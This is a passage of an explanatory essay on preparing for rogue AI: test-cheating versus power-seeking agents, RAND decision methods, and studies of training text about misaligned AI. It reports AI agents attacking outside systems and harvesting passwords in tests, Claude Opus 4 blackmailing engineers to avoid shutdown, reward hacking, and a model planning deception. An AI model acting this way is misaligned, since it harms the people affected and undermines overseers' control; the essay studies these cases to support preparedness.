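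A count of known incidents can't settle this, because it leaves out any system that hid successfully and is too small to rule out rare events. Even if investigators proved that none of METR's 44 incidents was a bid for power, such bids could still make up nearly 7 per cent of incidents like these by the usual statistical standard.

### Signs that would tell the two apart

The most useful signs are those that a wish to pass a test would not explain.

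| | An agent cheating on a test | An agent seeking lasting power |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it deceives | Mainly the scorer | The people who could stop it |
| What it takes | Whatever might affect its score | Also money, computers or copies of itself that have no bearing on the score |
| When the test ends | It has no reason to continue | It tries to keep running |
| When the scoring changes | Its behaviour changes too | Its behaviour changes little |

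Measured this way, the July agents look much more like cheats. They rarely deceived people, and when they did, it was mostly by giving malicious files harmless-sounding names. The evidence on what they would have done after the test is poor, because most of the leading agents stopped abruptly early on 12 July. Something outside their control probably shut them down.

Researchers could get better evidence on the last row by rerunning the test in a properly sealed environment and telling some agents, truthfully, that nobody checks how they obtained the answer. The result would support METR's account if those agents handed in their answers and stopped, but not if they went on collecting passwords. Investigators would need access to the model, which METR wants outside experts to have after serious incidents, according to The Decoder.

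In early experiments, OpenAI gave models the instructions and tools that its customers' agents normally have, and their tendency to attack outside systems during ExploitGym fell to less than 1 per cent of its previous level. This suggests that the behaviour depends heavily on the setting. But a system waiting for a better opportunity would also behave well where people watch it most closely.

Investigators can use harmless incidents to estimate how often each sign appears when no bid for power is under way. No bid for power has been confirmed, so they can't measure how often the signs appear during one, and the 80 per cent in the Bayes example remains a guess. They can also set traps, such as a fake password that no honest task requires, and OpenAI is adding tripwires that rely on deception. An agent trying hard to pass a test might still take the bait, so the trap has to offer something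 that wouldn't help it pass.

Under a new rule at OpenAI, staff need less evidence before they act. After the most serious alerts, they must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If the chance that an alarm is real is 7 per cent, a pause is worthwhile when the harm it would prevent is more than about 13 times the harm it would cause. The rule would have applied on 27 June only if the monitoring system had ranked a scan during a hacking test among its most serious alerts. The staff on call would then have needed proof that it was safe to continue the test, rather than a reason to stop it.

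## How can preparations be chosen when the opponent is unknown?

Governments deciding years ahead what to build can't agree on the chance of a hostile AI or on how capable it would be. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) calls this deep uncertainty, meaning that decision-makers do not know, or do not agree on, how likely future events are or which model best connects actions with results. By contrast, an engineer at OpenAI deciding whether to pause a test can compare the chance that an alarm is real with the harm that pausing or continuing could cause. Governments can still choose sensibly, but their choice depends on what they want to minimise.

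### Three ways to choose

Suppose a government can do nothing, invest in resilience (backup power, spare communications and tested shutdown procedures), or join other governments in halting the development of more capable AI. The table gives invented losses for three possible futures. The loss from halting is 40 in all of them, because people give up the benefits of better AI whether or not a hostile one would have appeared.

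| | No hostile AI | Hostile AI of human-level power | Far stronger hostile AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 60 | 100 |
| Resilience | 5 | 20 | 95 |
| Halt development | 40 | 40 | 40 |

If the government is willing to put probabilities on the futures, it can choose the option with the lowest expected loss. To calculate this for each option, it multiplies the loss in each future by that future's probability and adds up the results. With probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the expected loss is 22 for doing nothing, 17 for resilience and 40 for halting, so the government would choose resilience.

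A government that distrusts such probabilities can instead choose the option with the smallest worst-case loss. The worst-case losses are 100 for doing nothing, 95 for resilience and 40 for halting, so it halts. But it would halt even if the chance of a far stronger hostile AI were one in a million.

A government could instead minimise its maximum regret. Regret is the loss people suffer minus the smallest loss they could have had in the same future. If no hostile AI appears, a government that halted has a regret of 40, because doing nothing would have led to a loss of 0. If a far stronger hostile AI appears, a government that chose resilience has a regret of 55. The largest regret is 60 for doing nothing, 55 for resilience and 40 for halting, so halting is again the best choice.

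All these rankings follow from invented numbers, and modest changes reverse them. If the loss from halting were 50 instead of 40, its largest regret would be 50, compared with 45 for resilience. The worst-loss comparison is even more fragile because it depends on the assumption that a halt works. If a rival might continue in secret and build the far stronger AI, the worst loss from halting is at least 100, and resilience becomes the cautious choice.

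Adding an option that nobody would choose can also change which option has the smallest maximum regret. For example, a fourth option, speeding up development, might gain 18 if no hostile AI appears and lose 100 otherwise. None of the three methods would select it, but including it raises the regret from halting to 58 if AI turns out to be harmless. Resilience, whose maximum regret is still 55, then has the smallest. Whoever draws up the list of options can therefore influence the decision.

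### Why informed people disagree

People who accept every loss in the table and agree to minimise the expected loss can still want different policies. The next table gives the expected losses for three invented people.

| Probabilities of the three futures | Do nothing | Resilience | Halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptic: 0.94, 0.05, 0.01 | 4 | 6.65 | 40 |
| Planner: 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 22 | 17 | 40 |
| Pessimist: 0.3, 0.2, 0.5 | 62 | 53 | 40 |

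Neither the sceptic nor the pessimist is being careless. Narayanan and Kapoor, who regard AI as a controllable tool, would be close to the sceptic. Yudkowsky and Soares would consider the pessimist too optimistic. People may also disagree about the losses. Someone who expects AI to cure major diseases soon will put the loss from halting well above 40.

Some measures appeal to all three because they are useful even without a hostile AI. If backup systems prevented 5 points of damage from storms and ordinary hackers, the first loss in the resilience row would fall from 5 to 0. Resilience would then be as good as doing nothing in the first future and better in the other two, so the sceptic would have no reason to object. RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* asks which "no regret" investments would benefit societies whether or not a new risk materialises.

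Some of the capabilities that players asked for in RAND's games are good candidates. An electricity company already has reasons to keep spare equipment and a second communications network. Faster attribution helps the police find human criminals, and it could stop one government from blaming another for something an AI did. Rehearsed response plans take a few days of officials' time. The pessimist would support all of this too, though wide agreement on a measure may just mean that it takes little money or effort. She would point out that these preparations only reduce her most feared loss from 100 to 95.

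In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) hope to turn polarised arguments about AGI into work on concrete strategies. The table suggests this will work well for resilience but badly for a halt, where the three people disagree about the facts.

### Testing a plan's assumptions

RAND has developed two methods for planners who can't settle on probabilities. Dewar's *Assumption-Based Planning* describes one that starts from an existing plan. For example, a laboratory might plan to deal with a rogue agent by shutting down its data centre.

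1. The planners write down what the plan assumes. Someone will notice the agent, it runs only in that data centre, and the person on duty has the authority to switch the machines off.
2. They pick out the assumptions that are both "load-bearing", meaning that the plan fails without them, and vulnerable to plausible events. The assumption that the agent runs in only one place is both.
3. They choose signposts, which are events that would show that an assumption is failing. A large unexplained transfer of data out of the building would be one.
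4. They take shaping actions, which make the assumption more likely to hold. The laboratory could limit outgoing data so that nobody can copy a model quickly.
5. They take hedging actions, which prepare for the assumption to fail. The laboratory could arrange in advance for cloud companies to look for copies and stop them.

Dewar explains the difference between the last two steps with the example of a man driving to a romantic dinner in an unreliable car. Having the car repaired is a shaping action. Asking to borrow a neighbour's car is a hedging action, which he is less likely to think of.

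The method is most useful for assumptions nobody realised they were making. In late 2000 Dewar's team told a manufacturer's head of planning that his plans seemed to assume the economic boom would continue. He was taken aback but agreed to consider a downturn, and the market fell before the company had finished planning for one. If OpenAI had listed as a load-bearing assumption that its test agents were isolated, the message board that one of its teams saw in May 2026 would have been an obvious signpost that the assumption was in doubt.

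Dewar admits that the surprises the method has prevented are hard to count, and that planners can't list every way a plan could fail. He recommends that they show their list to outsiders, who often notice what is missing. Signposts are the weakest part of the method against an AI that hides its activities, so a planner who fears such an AI should put more into hedging.

### Testing a plan against many futures

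The other method, robust decision making, uses a computer to search for the conditions in which a plan fails. Lempert and colleagues describe it as running the analysis backward, because it begins with a plan instead of a prediction. The people involved first agree on their goals, their options and what they are unsure about. Analysts then run a model hundreds or thousands of times with different assumptions each time. They look for what the failures have in common and use what they find to improve the plan or compare it with others. Then they repeat the process.

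In 2007, a water agency in southern California tested a plan that had ignored climate change against 200 simulated futures. The plan cost at least 20 per cent more than expected in 120 of them. Three of the six uncertain factors explained most of the expensive cases: less rain, less of it reaching the underground reserves, and a larger effect of climate change on imported water. The plan did badly only when all three occurred together. When the agency kept the same first steps but checked every five years whether supply was falling behind, the number of expensive cases fell from 120 to about 30, and adding some recycling and storage reduced it to 25.

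Lempert and colleagues suggest asking what people would have to believe to reject one option for another, and the same question can be applied to the invented table. If the chance of a hostile AI of human-level power stays at 0.2 and the chance of a far stronger one is q, the expected loss from resilience is 8 + 90q. Halting has the lowest expected loss once q exceeds about 0.36. If better defences reduced the loss under resilience from 95 to 60 when the AI is far stronger, q would have to exceed 0.58 for halting to be the best option. The planner and the pessimist can now argue more productively, about whether q is above 0.36 and whether any defence could achieve that reduction.

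Planners using this method often look for a strategy with acceptable results in as many futures as possible, according to *Coping with the Wickedness of Public Policy Problems*. They again have to decide what counts as acceptable. If they can bear a loss of up to 25, resilience is acceptable in two of the three futures and halting in none. If they can bear a loss of up to 40, halting is acceptable in all three.

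Nobody has a model of a conflict with an AI comparable to the water agency's detailed model of its own supply, and running a bad model a thousand times mostly reveals the opinions of the people who built it. RAND's study of terrorism insurance is a more encouraging precedent, because it also dealt with opponents whose plans nobody knew. In 2007 the US Congress was considering whether to renew a federal guarantee for insurers. Two government bodies had estimated that the guarantee would cost taxpayers money, assuming that a future Congress would give uninsured victims nothing. RAND's analysts varied 17 factors and found that the guarantee saved money under almost any other assumption about Congress. This result held across a wide range of guesses, so they didn't have to predict the next attack. A conclusion about AI that survives such a test deserves more confidence than one that depends on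 a single probability.

### Contingency plans or prevention?

Joel Predd of RAND, who helped run the "Day After" games, argues for contingency plans in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (Chorev and Predd, 2025). He and Chorev point out that American presidents rarely choose their own crises. The attacks of September 2001, the Arab revolutions and Russia's invasion of Ukraine each overturned a president's strategy. Officials could see many of the underlying trends but had mostly failed to plan for the most difficult forms they might take. Chorev and Predd want leaders to be ready to adapt whether they are optimistic or pessimistic about AI. They also expect some ideas that now seem infeasible to look obvious after a crisis.

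*AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) draws on counter-terrorism, cybersecurity and pandemic planning, where experts prepare for threats without knowing their exact nature or timing. A health ministry can store masks and train staff before it knows which virus is coming. Similarly, an AI ministry could keep a list of data centres and the people who can switch them off.

The objection is that some losses leave nobody to carry out the plan. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) separates "bounded" loss of control, which people could still contain with difficulty and perhaps at great cost, from "strict" loss of control, which ends in human extinction. These roughly match the second and third futures in the table. Before its costs, resilience saves an average of 8.5 points at the planner's probabilities, and 8 come from the future with a hostile AI of human-level power. Someone who mainly fears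 the far stronger AI therefore has good reason to put prevention first. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, of the AI Futures Project, discusses a blueprint for a US–Chinese slowdown in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

Contingency plans might make prevention harder if leaders who think they can contain an accident take more risks. At the planner's probabilities, resilience would be no better than doing nothing if it made leaders reckless enough to raise the chance of the far stronger AI from 10 to about 16 per cent. There is little evidence on whether politicians and company directors would respond this way.

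A halt to AI development needs its own contingency plans. Governments would have to decide what to do if they found a secret project, or if an existing system escaped during the halt. A crisis may also make a halt politically possible, and officials could use that opportunity if they had a draft agreement ready. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025) recommends that developers prepare fast and flexible containment measures and prioritize safety research, and that governments strengthen security against model theft. When money is short, the choice between preparations should depend on whether a failure would leave time to respond. That also determines how valuable it is to wait and learn more before committing to a defence.

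### Preparations that provoke

Preparing also has a drawback that the table leaves out, because other governments will react to it. The political scientist Robert Jervis analysed this problem in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). When one state arms to make itself safer, its neighbours become less safe. They arm too, and the first state may end up worse off, even if nobody wanted to attack. Jervis argued that the danger depends on whether attack is easier than defence and whether other states can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones.

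Many preparations for a rogue AI do badly on the second point. A team that hunts for escaped copies in foreign data centres needs the same access and skills as a team of saboteurs. If Chinese officials discovered an American plan to disable data centres abroad in an emergency, they could reasonably suspect the emergency was an excuse. They might then move their computers underground and prepare to retaliate, which would make it harder to stop a real rogue AI in China.

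Even purely protective measures can provoke a rival. The deterrence that Hendrycks and colleagues propose depends on each state being able to sabotage the other's AI project. A state that hardened its data centres would weaken that threat, and its rival might attack before the work was finished, as states do in preventive wars. Planners can reduce this problem by starting with measures that protect the public without protecting an AI project, such as backup generators for hospitals. They can also tell rivals about the emergency plans and invite them to join some of the exercises.

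A hostile AI that weighs threats might react as a rival state would. If it learned of a plan to destroy it, it would have a reason to hide or strike first. This is one argument for Salib and Goldstein's proposal to give AIs legal rights. An AI that nobody had reason to fear might also acquire this motive if it read the plan.

### Could predicting a hostile AI help create one?

Text about hostile AI might also do harm if AI models are trained on it. Language models first learn by predicting what comes next in huge amounts of text. According to Anthropic's *persona selection model*, this teaches them to simulate the characters in that text, including science fiction robots. If most of the AIs in the text betray people, a model may learn that AIs behave this way. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *consider keeping your threat models private*, warns that publishing descriptions of how AI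 could do harm may make AI more likely to do it.

The post responded to a preliminary Anthropic experiment from 2025. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on invented documents claiming that Anthropic's model Claude often engages in reward hacking, or getting a high score in a way that violates the intent of the request. The documents discussed the behaviour without giving examples. In the largest model, the rate of reward hacking rose from 4.7 to 9.1 per cent. Documents claiming that Claude never did this lowered it to 3.5 per cent. One of the other models showed no increase. In a smaller model, adding more realistic training afterwards removed nearly all the increase in the worst behaviour, such as tampering with the tests.

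In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on different mixtures of text. They then asked each model to choose between an acceptable and a misaligned action in thousands of invented situations. For some of these situations, they had added training documents in which an AI faced a similar choice. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices.

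| Training text | Situations like those in the added documents | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45 | 40 |
| Ordinary text plus misaligned AI | 51 | 40 |
| Most text about AI removed | 31 | 22 |
| Ordinary text plus well-behaved AI | 9 | 6 |

The added text about misaligned AI had a small effect that didn't carry over to other situations. After the later training that turns a model into an assistant, the model trained on this text made fewer misaligned choices than the one trained only on ordinary text. However, adding such text near the end of the first stage of training produced a lasting increase. The fall from 45 to 31 per cent with filtering suggests that existing writing about AI does some harm. But the filter removed about 9 per cent of the original training text, including most discussion of AI, so the harm can't be attributed to warnings or emergency plans in particular.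 The models were also small and answered two-choice questions, and the researchers trained each version only once.

Anthropic thinks the effect has already appeared in one of its products. In tests set at a fictional company, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed engineers in up to 96 per cent of cases to avoid being shut down. Euronews (2026) quotes the company as blaming "internet text that portrays AI as evil". The published experiments support a weaker claim. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) found that a model misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario wasn't called Claude, as if it were falling back on a general idea of what AIs do. Training on documents about the values Anthropic wants Claude to have and on stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories weren't about blackmail. This shows that good examples help,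 but the researchers would have had to remove the bad ones and train again to show that those caused the problem.

According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in this test. Anthropic had trained Haiku 4.5 itself on similar situations, and it accepts that its checks can't rule out that a model would choose to do something catastrophic. The effect could also return. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, worries it may become far worse when models begin to think of themselves as superhuman AIs, which existing text portrays much more darkly.

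How a model's training documents portray people may also matter. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) trained copies of one model on documents that described the same uses of AI but gave the users different motives. The copy trained on exploitative users saw bad intentions in 78 per cent of harmless requests, compared with at most 2 per cent for the others. The researchers also placed one such copy in a simulated fishery with four ordinary ones, which could otherwise sustain the stock for the full 12 months. All 15 groups ran out of fish early, and in every run the suspicious copy privately planned to mislead the others.

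Kumar and colleagues also trained a copy on Tice's documents about misaligned AI. It rarely planned to deceive, and five of its 15 groups lasted the year. This suggests that the two kinds of text have different effects, so writers who worry about this effect should also consider how they portray people. For example, an emergency plan in which humans destroy every AI they can't control portrays humans as an enemy to any model that reads it.

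A single plan is unlikely to add enough text to change how a model behaves. Tice and colleagues added about five billion tokens, the word fragments that models process, to the main stage of training. A 100,000-word report contains roughly 130,000 tokens, so matching that amount would take some 38,000 reports. Keeping plans secret would also stop outsiders from pointing out assumptions the planners had missed. Developers have a better remedy, since adding examples of well-behaved AI worked much better in these experiments than removing examples of badly behaved AI. Tice and colleagues do see a case for filtering out technical details of how people monitor AI systems, because these details could help a model work out when nobody is watching.
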